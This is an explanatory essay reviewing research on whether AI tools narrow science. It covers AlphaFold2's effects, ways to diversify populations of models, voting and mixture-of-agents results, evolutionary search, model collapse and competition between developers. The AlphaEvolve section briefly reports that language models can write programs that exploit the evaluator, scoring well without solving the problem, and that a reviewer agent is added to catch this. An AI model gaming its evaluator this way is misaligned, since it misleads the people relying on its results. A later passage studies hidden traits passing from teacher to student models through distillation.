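Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, studied the wider research that uses protein structures, comparing proteins that had no experimental structure before AlphaFold2 with proteins that already had one. Basic research on the first group rose by 15% to 40% relative to the second. Attention remained very uneven because proteins that already had a structure had started with 9 to 18 times as many papers each. Early drug research showed no similar shift, which may be because it needs more basic results first. Innovation Growth Lab's *AI and science are colliding* similarly reports positive effects on exploration but moderate and mixed effects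 on patents and clinical work.

Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, reached a less optimistic conclusion. They compared proteins by how much of their structure AlphaFold2 predicts with high confidence. Where it predicts the whole structure with high confidence, further experiments on proteins with a known structure rose by 64%, but the number of first structures for unsolved proteins did not rise. Structures from families without any solved member fell by 48.8%, and structures with a new type of fold fell by 62.0%. Scientists were instead recording familiar proteins in new shapes or attached to other molecules. This work is valuable, and later AI systems need it, but those systems will also have fewer unfamiliar proteins to learn from.

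Both this result and Hill and Stein's can be true. Hill and Stein excluded papers about determining structures and counted research on topics such as a protein's function or its role in disease. A biologist who can download a predicted structure may study an unfamiliar protein without anyone solving its structure first, so biologists could study more proteins while structural biologists solve structures from fewer new families.

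Mohnen and Gans are harder to reconcile with Sun and colleagues, since both studied experimental structures and they disagree about the effect of confident predictions. They used different comparisons. Sun and colleagues projected an existing decline forward, which exaggerates AlphaFold2's effect if the decline was about to level off anyway. They also can't rule out that laboratories returned to more ambitious projects after the pandemic. Mohnen and Gans compared proteins over the same years, so a change that affected all proteins equally wouldn't bias their results. But well-predicted proteins tend to be ones scientists already knew more about, and interest in those might have changed differently even without AlphaFold2. Mohnen and Gans adjusted for several such differences but may have missed others.

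### When a tool makes the unfamiliar easier

Sun and colleagues offer their results as an answer to the worry that Hao and colleagues raised. They argue that the direction of research depends on where a tool improves the odds of success most. If *z* is a project's distance from existing knowledge, the improvement is

r(z) = chance of success with the tool / chance of success without it

Suppose a tool raises the chance of success from 50% to 60% for a familiar electrolyte and from 5% to 15% for an unfamiliar one. This multiplies the first chance by 1.2 and the second by 3, so the unfamiliar electrolyte becomes relatively more attractive. If the chances instead rose to 75% and 5.5%, they would be multiplied by 1.5 and 1.1, and laboratories would have more reason to stay with the familiar one. Sun and colleagues call the first kind of tool frontier-expanding and the second data-reinforcing.

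Hill and Stein's example of a data-reinforcing tool is molecular replacement, an older technique that uses a known structure as a starting point for solving a similar one. It was little help with proteins that had no solved relatives. Hill and Stein found that AlphaFold2 predictions can now serve as the starting point, which makes the technique useful for these proteins too. By the end of their data, scientists started from a prediction in more than half of the structures they solved by molecular replacement for proteins without a close solved relative, compared with about 10% for other proteins.

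The AlphaFold2 case shows that a field can share one dominant tool without everyone converging on the same questions. AlphaFold2 predicts the same structure for everyone studying a particular protein, but its predictions differ from protein to protein, much like the personalised advice that preserved diversity in Fazelpour's simulation. A chatbot that proposes hypotheses could narrow research even if AlphaFold2 didn't, because it influences which questions researchers choose, whereas AlphaFold2 doesn't recommend which protein to study.

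Scientists who rely on the same tool also share its errors. Hill and Stein cite a comparison of about 100 proteins in which AlphaFold2 clearly misplaced roughly 10% of the amino acids whose positions it had rated with very high confidence. Structural biologists can still catch such errors because they have kept doing experiments, and the number of new experimental structures has hardly changed since 2021.

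### Careers and funding

Scientists may choose similar projects because those projects help their careers, whatever tools they have. The psychologists Traberg, Roozenbeek and van der Linden argued in 2026 that funding and career incentives draw researchers to the same AI topics. Hao and colleagues found large career advantages for scientists who use AI, which fits the claim about careers. The claim about funding fits their results less well, because they found that funding priority hardly affected which topics attracted AI. Their study doesn't test either claim directly, however, because it covered AI as a tool in the natural sciences and left out the fields where researchers study AI itself.

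Evans's group also blames incentives. *The Thrill of Surprise*, the group's University of Chicago summary of the study, says that without deliberate intervention, local incentives will probably keep pushing scientists to optimise what they already know. In *AI won’t fix a broken system*, Requarth objects that companies, funders and policymakers treat AI as a way to speed up science without asking what is slowing it down.

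Mohnen and Gans suggest paying for the experiments that laboratories neglect under these incentives. A laboratory that solves the first structure in an unfamiliar family gives every later AI system something new to learn from, but it receives little of that benefit itself. Grants, prizes or contracts could reward such work. The Protein Structure Initiative, an American programme that ran from 2000 to 2017, is a precedent. It chose proteins from large families without any known structure. Fewer than 3% of those proteins ended up with a published structure, and each success cost roughly $66,000 to $138,000. Few laboratories would accept those odds without dedicated funding, even if they used AI models.

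None of these studies compares a field that relies on one language model with a field that uses many, so the published record doesn't yet show whether the remedy that Singer and Garzino Demo propose would work. To make that comparison, researchers would need to know which models each team had consulted for ideas. They would also have to account for the possibility that curious teams both try more models and choose more unusual questions.

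## Tests of ways to build a diverse population of models

Experiments can test the remedy more directly. Singer and Garzino Demo suggest three ways to make a team of AI agents more diverse. Developers can sample one model's answers more randomly (which they call stochasticity), use prompts to give copies of it different perspectives (perspective), or combine models with different training data or architectures (constitution). Changing a setting or a prompt costs almost nothing, while building a new kind of model can be very expensive, so it matters how much diversity the cheap methods can produce.

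### Two things that don't count as a team

Besides shared blind spots, Singer and Garzino Demo object that the experts in a mixture-of-experts model divide up the text instead of building on each other's work, and that together they produce one set of probabilities for the next word. So if a model with a hundred experts tends to suggest carbonates, a laboratory can't get a second opinion from its experts.

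They consider self-criticism useful, but not an independent check. Some evidence supports their caution. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) tested an agent that repeatedly revised product ideas to make them bolder. The researchers expected more variety, but the revisions greatly reduced it, perhaps because the agent pushed every idea towards the same notion of boldness. The survey *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) cites a study in which further critique and revision often added little after three rounds.

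### Higher temperatures

The simplest way to get variety from one model is to raise the temperature for some of its copies. Those copies will then sometimes produce a word that the others would be unlikely to produce, which may stop them from repeating the same ideas.

In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) asked native and non-native English speakers to write metaphors. Some participants worked without AI, some received ideas from it, and some used it only to polish explanations of their own metaphors. Dong and Yakura then simulated every participant by giving a model the person's age, sex, education, first language and other details. To measure variety, they calculated how similar each metaphor was to the average of the others on the same topic.

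Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 2.0 made the simulated metaphors more varied, but their similarity levelled off at about 0.50. Similarity was about 0.45 among metaphors from people who had received ideas from AI, and between 0.40 and 0.42 among those from people without AI. Only GPT-4o mini at a temperature of 2.0 fell below the 0.50 level, and about one in seven of its words was gibberish.

Running a model at a high temperature therefore takes little compute, but someone has to discard the nonsense. Raising the temperature also doesn't change the order of the model's preferences, so if two companies' models both rank carbonates first and nitriles last, they will do so at any temperature.

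### Personas and planned directions

Dong and Yakura's simulation also tests perspective, because each copy of a model had a different persona. Metaphors from every simulated group were less varied than those from every human group, including people who had received ideas from AI. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached 75.3% of the diversity of people without AI. Dong and Yakura also had simulated non-native speakers think of metaphors in their first language and then translate them. This made the metaphors from all three models more varied, but none reached the human range.

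The result is evidence against replacing a varied group of people with personas. But the personas described people's backgrounds, while Singer and Garzino Demo want to assign expertise and ways of reasoning. Telling a model to think like a fire-safety engineer might change its electrolyte proposals more than telling it to be 43 years old. The study is also an unreviewed preprint about metaphors, and Dong and Yakura did not preregister the simulations.

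Researchers have tested giving agents more varied roles when generating research ideas. *Exploring Design of Multi-Agent LLM Dialogues for Research Ideation* (2025) varied the number of agents, the number of discussion rounds and the range of personas. Increasing each made the ideas more diverse, and more varied critics made the final proposals more feasible, but GPT-4 was the only judge of quality. *AI for Auto-Research* describes VirSci, a simulated research community that worked best with eight agents, five rounds of discussion and an intermediate level of diversity. Its ideas scored 5.24 for novelty, compared with 4.94 for a single-agent system. However, *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026) notes that some ways of connecting agents in a discussion make them converge too early.

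A user can also ask a model for different answers without inventing any personas. *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation* (Ibrahim, Azad and Baten, 2026) compared several ways to do this. Three models wrote slogans, very short stories and unusual uses for everyday objects, with 150 answers to each prompt. In one condition, the prompt asked for an answer that would stand out from others the model might give. In another, the model first named five broad directions, then wrote 30 answers in each. The table shows how much these methods raised the average semantic distance between answers.

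| Model | "Stand out" | Five directions and "stand out" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.06 | +0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.05 | +0.13 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.04 | +0.17 |

The "stand out" instruction used about 10% more tokens than the ordinary prompt. For GPT-5.4, also planning the directions used 61% more. Showing GPT-5.4 some earlier answers and asking it to differ from them worked about as well, but used 3.7 times as many tokens as the ordinary prompt, because the model had to write the earlier answers first. With planned directions, seven or eight answers typically covered as many regions of meaning, and as evenly, as 150 ordinary ones.

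These gains are large for the resources used, and automatic quality scores generally rose too. But Ibrahim and colleagues had no human judges or human comparison group. Their tasks were also creative ones, where an odd answer does less harm than in a laboratory.

The model also generates the planned directions. Suppose it divides electrolytes into carbonates, ethers, nitriles, ceramics and polymers. A laboratory that asks for ideas in each direction will get more variety than before, but forty laboratories that do the same may all get the same five directions and miss any family the model left out. Laboratories could avoid some of this by supplying their own directions, much as personalised advice preserved variety in the simulations.

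People can supply that kind of direction. In the study of product ideas, diversity was 0.739 when a person chose the problem and an AI agent proposed the solution, compared with 0.575 when an agent refined its own ideas twice. People who worked without AI still produced the most diverse ideas. In Dong and Yakura's study, participants who used AI only to polish their explanations produced metaphors about as varied as those of people who didn't use AI.

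### When a vote among models helps

The benefit of using different models also depends on how they work together. Singer and Garzino Demo describe flat teams, in which agents vote or debate as a jury would, and hierarchies, in which a lead agent divides a problem among specialists and combines their work. In the most separated arrangement, groups pursue competing aims and share only finished results, which other groups review or try to replicate. Singer and Garzino Demo think this separation protects risky ideas that a cautious lead agent might reject.

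A vote is the easiest arrangement to analyse. Suppose a laboratory asks three models which additive will stop an electrolyte from breaking down. There are many possible answers, but only one is right, and each model finds it 80% of the time. The laboratory accepts an answer if at least two models give it. If the models make independent errors, the vote is right with probability

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

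Suppose that on half of all such questions the three models all give the same answer, right or wrong. The correlation between their errors is then 0.5, and the vote is right 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.896 = 84.8% of the time. The table also shows how often at least one model is right, which matters if the laboratory can test every suggestion.

| Correlation between errors | The vote is right | At least one model is right |
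|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.6% | 99.2% |
| 0.5 | 84.8% | 89.6% |
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |

A correlation of 0.5 halves the benefit of having three models. Real models share errors, so a vote among them will produce less than the gain in the first row.

Weak members can do even more harm. If one model is right 90% of the time and the other two 70%, a majority vote is right only 86.8% of the time, even if their errors are independent. The laboratory would do better to use the best model alone. But if it can test every suggestion, the weaker models are very useful, because at least one of the three is right 99.1% of the time.

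### Mixed teams at equal cost

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, tested a method in which several models answer a request and another model combines their answers into a better one. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how well models follow instructions, a mixed team of open models scored 65.1%, compared with 57.5% for GPT-4o. But the team had several attempts and GPT-4o had one, so the team's higher score may have come from the extra attempts and not from the variety of models.

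*Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) separated the two explanations by using six answers from each kind of team. The mixed team supplied one answer from each of six models, and the other team supplied six answers from the best of those models, WizardLM. The same Qwen model combined the answers in both cases. The mixed team won 59.1% of comparisons with GPT-4's reference answers, and the WizardLM team won 65.7%.

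The mixed team had weaker members. WizardLM alone won 53.1% of its comparisons, while the mixed team's six models averaged about 37%. Two of the six were Qwen models, so the team was also less mixed than it could have been. The winning team involved a second model too, because Qwen combined WizardLM's answers. In a further test, one model wrote and combined all the answers, and this still improved on its single answers by two or three points.

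Li and colleagues also tried models with different training: a general model, a mathematics specialist and a programming specialist. They tested 13 mixtures on questions about general knowledge, computer code and mathematics. The general model combined the answers in every case. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Source of the six answers | Knowledge | Code | Mathematics | Average |
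|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two from each model | 67.9 | 42.9 | 64.4 | 58.4 |
| Three from each specialist (the best mixture on average) | 65.8 | 47.0 | 67.3 | 60.0 |
| Six from the best model for each subject | 69.0 | 50.8 | 68.4 | 62.7 |

Achieving the result in the last row requires knowing which model suits each question, which is easy for school mathematics but much harder for an open research problem. Without this knowledge, a user might choose the model with the best overall record, the programming specialist. Six answers from it averaged 59.7%, slightly worse than the best of the 13 mixtures but better than 11 of them. Mixing therefore worked about as well as using one model, if the user picked the right mixture.

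Diversity helped when quality stayed the same. Li and colleagues compared about 70 combinations of models and temperatures to estimate how the answers' average accuracy and their diversity, measured by the Vendi score, separately affected the team's score. In mathematics, an increase of one standard deviation in accuracy raised the team's score by 4.7 points, and the same increase in diversity raised it by 2.8. The gap was wider for code (4.5 and 1.4) and narrower for general knowledge (2.6 and 1.8).

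Another test is consistent with the voting example. Li and colleagues combined 30 answers from a small Qwen model, then added answers from a Llama model that was about as accurate. Accuracy rose by around 2%. When they instead added answers from the programming specialist, which was 5% less accurate on these questions, accuracy fell by more than 1.5%.

Debate might make better use of variety than combining answers does, because each model can respond to the others' objections. But the evidence for debate has the same problem with unequal effort. Li and colleagues cite a study in which one model with a carefully designed prompt sometimes matched a group of agents in discussion. In that study, discussion mainly helped when the single model's prompt was inadequate.

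These results weaken the idea that a mixed team is usually better, but they don't refute Singer and Garzino Demo. The tests used models from 2024 and earlier, and questions where the goal is to agree on one good answer. A laboratory that wants forty different hypotheses has no reason to combine them into one. For such a laboratory, it matters more whether the best mixture contains good ideas that repeated sampling would miss, which Li and colleagues didn't measure.

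### Specialists and systems that aren't chatbots

These teams consisted entirely of language models that learned from large collections of text. Singer and Garzino Demo hope for deeper differences, such as those between a model trained on legal texts and one trained on biology papers, or between a transformer and a logic-based system.

Such systems exist, and some are older than chatbots. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes Adam, a robot scientist that studied yeast genes. Adam represented background knowledge and competing hypotheses in formal logic. It chose experiments that could distinguish between the hypotheses, carried them out with laboratory robots, and revised the probability of each hypothesis. A system like this does not produce hypotheses by continuing text in a typical way, so that process is unlikely to lead it to the ideas that chatbots produce most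 often. It is also designed to consider several hypotheses at once.

But Adam was limited to one area of biology and to hypotheses that its logical language could express. King's survey does not test whether adding such a system to a team of language models improves the team's ideas. The evidence on smaller changes in architecture is also limited, because the comparison of Mamba and transformer models used only one model of each design.

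Singer and Garzino Demo expect the costs of diverse AI teams to be manageable and often negligible. This may be true of running several existing models, but not of building new ones. A company that wants a model with a different approach to chemistry may have to pretrain it again on different text, and a logic-based system needs experts to write down what a field knows. Even then, the new systems may have the same gaps as the scientific record, and changing the models doesn't change funders or journals.

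### Varied first ideas in machine-learning research

Most of these experiments measure creativity or exam answers, but Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025), in *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*, studied agents that do a kind of research. The agents took part in 75 past machine-learning competitions, such as one to detect abusive comments, and earned medals if they did well enough against each competition's leaderboard. The team analysed 11,000 attempts by agents using six different language models.

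At the start of each attempt, the agents proposed up to five ideas. Audran-Reiss and colleagues recorded which type of machine-learning model each idea would use and measured the variety of these choices by their entropy. Agents with more varied choices tended to win more medals, with a correlation of 0.57. This doesn't show that variety caused the success, because the agents formed two groups. Those based on o3 and OpenAI's open models were more varied and more successful than the rest, but they may also have been more capable.

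The program that controls the language model also affected variety. When o3 ran in a program called AIDE, two types of model made up 70% of its first ideas, while in another program, AIRA-Greedy, the four most common types made up 68%. A laboratory can therefore change how varied a language model's ideas are by changing the instructions and software around it.

Audran-Reiss and colleagues then tested whether varied ideas improve performance, using an agent based on DeepSeek R1. Normally, the agent saw its earlier ideas, and its instructions told it to vary its approach and to start with a simple idea before proposing more complex ones. In the changed version, the agent still saw its earlier ideas, but its instructions told it to propose similar ones and didn't mention complexity. The changed agents did worse across 22 competitions, with two control programs and ten repetitions.

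This is good evidence that making an agent repeat itself harms its results. It is weaker evidence that agents should be more varied than they normally are, because the experiment only reduced variety. The changed instructions also removed the request for more complex ideas, and that request might have improved results for reasons unrelated to variety. The variety came from prompts to one model, so the experiment supports varying perspective more than varying constitution.

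### Evolutionary search on separate islands

A search program can also preserve variety when a single language model supplies all the ideas. Google DeepMind's FunSearch and its successor AlphaEvolve do this for problems whose solutions are computer programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes AlphaEvolve as an evolutionary system whose two main parts are a language model that changes programs and an evaluator that scores them.

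AlphaEvolve can keep the programs in separate groups, called islands, to prevent them from becoming too alike. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) gives typical settings of up to 25 programs on five islands for a related system. If a laboratory wanted a program that designs electrolyte mixtures, the search would work roughly as follows.

1. A researcher supplies a simple starting program, instructions for the language model, and an evaluator that simulates the conductivity of each mixture.
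2. The system puts programs on five islands. On each island, it selects the best program 70% of the time and otherwise explores other candidates.
3. The language model rewrites the selected program, perhaps with some successful earlier programs as inspiration.
4. The evaluator runs the new program and scores the mixture it designs. The system stores good programs and deletes others when it runs out of space.
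5. From time to time, the system copies the best program on an island to the neighbouring islands.

Without islands, the first successful program can quickly replace all the others. Suppose a carbonate program scores 0.7 and the best ceramic program scores 0.6. In one shared pool, the system would mostly select and rewrite the carbonate program. If the ceramic program has its own island, the language model can keep improving it, perhaps until it scores 0.9. Copying programs between islands then spreads the discovery. This is another example of transient diversity, with communication limited as it is between laboratories in a ring.

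AlphaEvolve can also preserve variety with a method called MAP-Elites, which groups programs by features such as length and complexity and keeps the best one in each group. The best short program is therefore kept even if a longer one scores higher.

Both methods depend on the evaluator, which can be slow. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) notes that evaluation often uses most of the computing effort, and that one AlphaEvolve project allowed up to 1,000 seconds per program. At that rate, checking 1,000 programs one after another could take more than eleven days. The language model may also write programs that score highly without solving the problem. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) therefore adds a second agent that reviews programs and rejects those that exploit the evaluator.

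### More variety without better results

In *FML-bench*, Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) compared island-based search with other strategies. They gave six research agents 18 machine-learning tasks, such as making a model fairer or more robust. Every agent used GPT-5.4, had 100 steps to improve a working program, and attempted each task three times, for 324 runs.

The table shows three of the agents. The greedy agent keeps a change only if the result improves, and the tree-search agent develops several lines of work. The number of solution families is an estimate from the reported averages.

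| Agent | Average improvement | Solution families per run | Greatest distance from the starting program |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist v2 (tree search) | 0.193 | 3.5 | 140 |
| Autoresearch (greedy) | 0.192 | 2.8 | 111 |
| OpenEvolve (islands) | 0.151 | 6.6 | 42 |

OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve's design, produced the most varied solutions, which shows that a single language model can produce varied solutions if the search preserves variety. But its solutions stayed close to the starting program, and it improved the results less than the two leading agents did. Across all the runs, the share of steps that led to a new family of solutions was almost uncorrelated with success (0.01).

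This seems to contradict Audran-Reiss and colleagues, but the tasks were different. Their agents had to choose an approach from scratch, so a varied set of first ideas could help them avoid a bad choice. Zou's agents started with an approach that already worked. The correlation also combines 18 very different tasks. On one, every agent's average improvement was at least 0.79, while on another no agent averaged more than 0.06. These differences between tasks could hide a benefit of variety within each task.

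Zou and colleagues found signs that the value of a broad search depends on how often small changes help. The greedy agent ranked first on tasks where many small changes brought improvements, but sixth on tasks where few did. They then built an agent that searches greedily and explores several directions only once it stops making progress. Its average improvement was 0.208, slightly above the best of the original six. A laboratory with a promising electrolyte might refine it first and look for alternatives once refinement stops helping. Judging by the simulated communities of scientists, though, waiting can be risky if everyone is refining the same electrolyte.

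Some researchers want to apply these search methods to research ideas. *IDEAgent* (2026) argues that a search for ideas should pursue quality and diversity together, because systems that pursue only one tend to produce either near-duplicates or many trivial and unsound proposals. Ideas are harder to evaluate than programs, because a computer can check how fast a program runs but can't reliably determine whether an unusual question about electrolytes is worth three years of work. If a language model scores the ideas instead, it may give familiar ones higher scores, and the search would then remove the variety that the islands had protected.

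## What keeps a population of models diverse or makes it converge

Programs on separate islands stay different because the search system limits copying between them. The models that scientists use have no such barrier. Their developers compete for the same customers and collect training text from the same web, which now includes writing by other companies' models. These pressures could make a population of models uniform even if it started out diverse.

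### How rare ideas vanish

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when each generation of a model learns from the previous generation's output. They call the resulting damage "model collapse". Rare content disappears first, and later the output may lose most of its variety and bear little resemblance to the original data.

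Suppose that 100 papers on electrolytes include 60 on carbonates, 30 on ethers, nine on nitriles and one on a ceramic. A model learns these shares perfectly and writes 100 new papers, choosing the topic of each at random in the same proportions. The chance that none of them is about ceramics is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If that happens, a second model that learns only from the new papers will never write about ceramics, and neither will its successors.

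Diversity, measured as the chance that two random papers concern different families, is multiplied on average by 1 − 1/*M* in each generation, where *M* is the number of papers. With 100 papers, diversity halves in 69 generations. With a million papers, overall diversity falls by less than 0.01% over the same period, but an idea that appears in only one paper still has a 37% chance of vanishing in the first generation.

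Real models can lose rare ideas faster than this, because they learn imperfectly and because common settings exclude unlikely words. With top-p at 0.9, both nitriles and ceramics could disappear in the first generation. Shumailov and colleagues tested collapse by repeatedly training a small language model on its own continuations of Wikipedia articles. Later generations predicted human-written text less well. They also produced more text to which the first model would have assigned high probability, along with some errors that it would never have produced. When every generation was also trained on a random 10% of the original text, performance fell only slightly.

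Collapse makes each model narrower but doesn't necessarily make different models alike. If forty laboratories each trained a separate line of models on its own output, every line in the example would eventually settle on one family. On average, 24 lines would settle on carbonates, 12 on ethers and most of the other four on nitriles. The web is much closer to a single pool of papers shared by all the laboratories. If all forty lines learned from such a pool, they would lose the same families at the same time.

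### Keeping the original data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that developers don't usually discard their old data. They trained a series of small language models on children's stories, either replacing the collection with each new model's stories or adding them to it. Replacing the collection made the models worse with every round, but adding to it didn't. Models still got worse when the collection grew at the same rate but contained only the newest model's stories, so the larger amount of data doesn't fully explain the difference.

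They also proved a version of this result for simple linear models. With replacement, every round adds the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. With accumulation, new data make up a shrinking share of the collection, and the error that round *i* adds shrinks in proportion to 1/*i*². Since the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65, the total added error stays below 1.65 times the error from the first round.

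But a limit on average error doesn't guarantee that rare ideas survive. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated the test with pictures of faces, accumulation preserved large differences, such as gender, but the models seemed to stop producing details such as glasses. In electrolyte research, models may similarly stop proposing the ceramic.

Researchers also disagree about how much protection old data gives. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes two remedies from earlier work, keeping past data and regularly adding new real data. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a more pessimistic result, in which collapse persists even when developers mix real and synthetic data, and suggests that each training round may need fresh real data. Scientific experiments produce fresh data, but if laboratories choose them from models' suggestions, most new measurements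 will concern families that the models already suggest most often.

### Populations that learn from their own output

Models that share a pool of text may still be able to correct each other. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, compared populations of one, two, four and sixteen small models, starting each population from copies of one pretrained model. They divided a fixed amount of Wikipedia text randomly among the models in a population and trained each model on its part. They then had the models write continuations, which they pooled, shuffled and divided equally for the next round. They did this for ten rounds and measured how well the models predicted human-written Wikipedia text.

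The single model did best at first, because it trained on all the original text, while each model in the population of sixteen trained on only a sixteenth of it. The single model then deteriorated quickly, while the population of sixteen started badly but improved. Averaged over all ten rounds, a population of four did best in both model families that Hodel and West tested. With models almost three times as large, a population of sixteen did best. Replacing 10% of the model-written text with original text in each round reduced the differences between populations but hardly changed the best population size.

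The best number of models depends on two effects of dividing the data among them. A model trained on a smaller share learns less while the text is good, but it is also harmed less once the text has become worse than what the model has already learned. Hodel and West also think that a model learns more from other models' output than from its own. A model trained mostly on papers about carbonates learns little from its own papers on carbonates, but it may learn something from another model's papers on ethers. In follow-up tests, the amount of data alone didn't fully explain the results.

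These results support having several models, but they don't show that the models stay different. Hodel and West defined diversity as the number of models, so any sixteen models had a diversity of sixteen. They mainly measured how accurately the models predicted, not how much their answers differed. From the second round, all the models trained on random parts of one pool of data, so they may have grown more alike even as the population resisted collapse. The models were also thousands of times smaller than commercial ones.

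### Distillation and hidden relatives

Developers also deliberately train models on other models' output. In distillation, a student model learns to imitate the answers of a teacher model, which is usually larger and more expensive to run. If the teacher proposes carbonates 70% of the time, a student that imitates it well will do the same. Two companies that distil from the same teacher will therefore offer related models under different names.

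Bisht and colleagues worry that student models may also inherit traits that nobody can see in the teacher's answers. They cite an experiment by Cloud and colleagues, who told a teacher model that it loved an animal, such as the cat, and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any answer that contained anything but numbers and trained a student on the rest. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it was more likely to name the teacher's.

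Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that this effect is fragile. They used LoRA, a training method that leaves the model's original parameters alone and adjusts a small set of added ones. The effect was strongest with an intermediate number of added parameters, and it disappeared when they adjusted all of the model's original parameters instead. It also depended on the standing instruction at the start of each conversation. For example, students trained on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers with the Qwen model's default instruction mentioned a wolf in as many as 50.4% of their answers when that instruction was present, but in only 12.9% when it was removed, compared with 8.9% before training.

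In these tests, the teacher and student were also copies of the same model, so the results are poor evidence that hidden traits pass between different companies' models. Nief and colleagues couldn't examine the OpenAI models in which Cloud's team had reliably found the effect, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its training service works. Ordinary imitation is probably the larger problem for diversity, since it doesn't depend on a hidden signal. It can happen by accident when pretraining text includes old chatbot answers.

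A laboratory that wants a second opinion therefore needs to know which models are related, and it can't reliably tell this from company names. Hodel and West propose that developers disclose more about training data and procedures, and consider this the most feasible of their policies. It would build on existing formats such as model cards, short documents that describe a model.

### Why developers and users converge

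Models could become alike even without learning from one another. The OECD essay *Is there a narrowing of AI research?* describes two economic reasons. First, a technology becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. Graphics processors for computer games happened to make deep learning cheap, which gave companies more reason to invest in data, chips and software that suited it. Second, research teams gain little from developing a second-best method, even if the field would benefit from having one. A team racing to top a benchmark will usually improve the dominant method instead.

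The OECD essay's evidence comes from a 2020 study by Klinger and colleagues of about 100,000 AI papers. The variety of topics had grown since the late 2000s, but the growth stalled in the mid-2010s and may have started to reverse. Companies worked on a narrower range of topics than universities did, and company papers received more citations. The study can't show that companies caused the narrowing. It also predates ChatGPT and covers research topics rather than models, so it is only background for whether today's models are converging. The essay acknowledges that concentration may simply save researchers from wasting effort on dead ends.

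Users add to the pressure to converge when they choose the top-ranked model. Each user may be right to do so, like the laboratories in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, even if everyone would do better with a mixture of models.

### When rivals gain by being different

Raghavan (2024), in *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, studied how competition can encourage diversity. When people lose customers or attention by producing the same thing as their rivals, they have a reason to produce something else.

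His simplest example also works for electrolytes. Two laboratories each choose between a carbonate worth 3 and a ceramic worth 2, and if they choose the same one, they split its value. If the other laboratory chooses the carbonate with probability *p*, the average payoffs are

carbonate: 3(1 − *p*/2)  ceramic: 2(1 − (1 − *p*)/2) = 1 + *p*

These are equal when *p* is 0.8, so at that point neither laboratory can gain by changing its strategy. The table compares this with other arrangements.

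| How the laboratories choose | Chance that each picks the carbonate | Average total value found |
|---|---|---|
| Both take the most valuable option | 100% | 3.0 |
| Each does what is best for itself | 80% | 3.6 |
| Both follow the best shared strategy | 60% | 3.8 |
| They agree to take one each | One picks it, the other doesn't | 5.0 |

Competition makes the laboratories more varied than they would be if they ignored each other, but less varied than would be best for both together. Raghavan proves that this holds generally in his model, and that more competitors or a larger penalty for similarity increase variety.

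He then tested the idea with a word game in which players name something that fits a category and starts with a given letter. Players score less if others give the same answer. Of six small language models, Llama 3.1 was the best for a single player. It gave a valid answer 92% of the time, compared with 68% for Phi 3.5. But Llama had few good alternatives to its first answer, and as the number of players grew, most of them did better by choosing Phi. A model that scores worse on an ordinary benchmark can therefore be the better choice for someone with many rivals.

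In this game, switching models changed the ranking of answers much more than rewording the prompt did. That seems more hopeful than the finding that hypotheses from different companies' models are nearly as similar as repeated hypotheses from one model. But Raghavan's measure counts answers as different whenever they are written differently, even "swordfish" and "sword fish", while the study of hypotheses measured similarity of meaning. The word game may therefore exaggerate how much variety a laboratory gains by switching models.

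It is also unclear how well the model describes science. The first laboratory to make a discovery gets most of the credit, which strongly penalizes duplication. But researchers can benefit from working on the same topic as others, because they share methods, data and an audience that cites their papers. If those benefits outweigh the penalty, competition will not produce diversity. Raghavan limits his claims to markets where competitors do worse when they are similar.

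### Funding, computing and data

Governments and funders could try to change these incentives. The OECD essay recommends funding projects that depart from deep learning and tolerating more failures among them. Hodel and West suggest subsidies for specialised models that learn from less common data or serve minority communities, and perhaps limits on the dominance of individual models. They cite precedents in banking, where the United States has a policy of preserving minority-owned banks and exempts credit unions from federal tax. But they report no trial of such subsidies for AI, and a funder would still need a way to check that the models it pays for produce different ideas.

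The essay also proposes public computing and data, so that academics depend less on companies. The US National Science Foundation began piloting a shared national AI resource in 2024. Cheaper computing would make it easier for a university to pretrain an unusual model, but it wouldn't give the university a reason to. Klinger and colleagues found that some leading universities already had research profiles much like those of companies. A public dataset could even make models more alike if everyone trained on it. Public data would add more variety if it included what papers leave out, such as failed experiments and the working knowledge that Fazelpour and colleagues consider necessary for personalised advice.

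### Measuring what a model adds

Rankings could also reward models for adding to what other models find. Suppose there are ten good electrolytes. Model A finds eight of them, model B finds seven of the same eight, and model C finds four, including the two that A misses. An ordinary benchmark would rank B above C, but a laboratory that already uses A would gain two electrolytes from C and none from B.

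Raghavan recommends evaluating models jointly for this reason. He sees a first step in LMArena, a website where users choose between answers from two anonymous models. He suspects that letting users choose among more than two would change the ranking, because similar models would split the votes and a distinctive one could do well, but he hasn't tested this. Hodel and West want someone to monitor similarity across the population of models, as an early warning of losses that ordinary benchmarks miss. Researchers have already made such comparisons in individual studies, but no one has tried either proposal as a regular part of ranking or regulating models.

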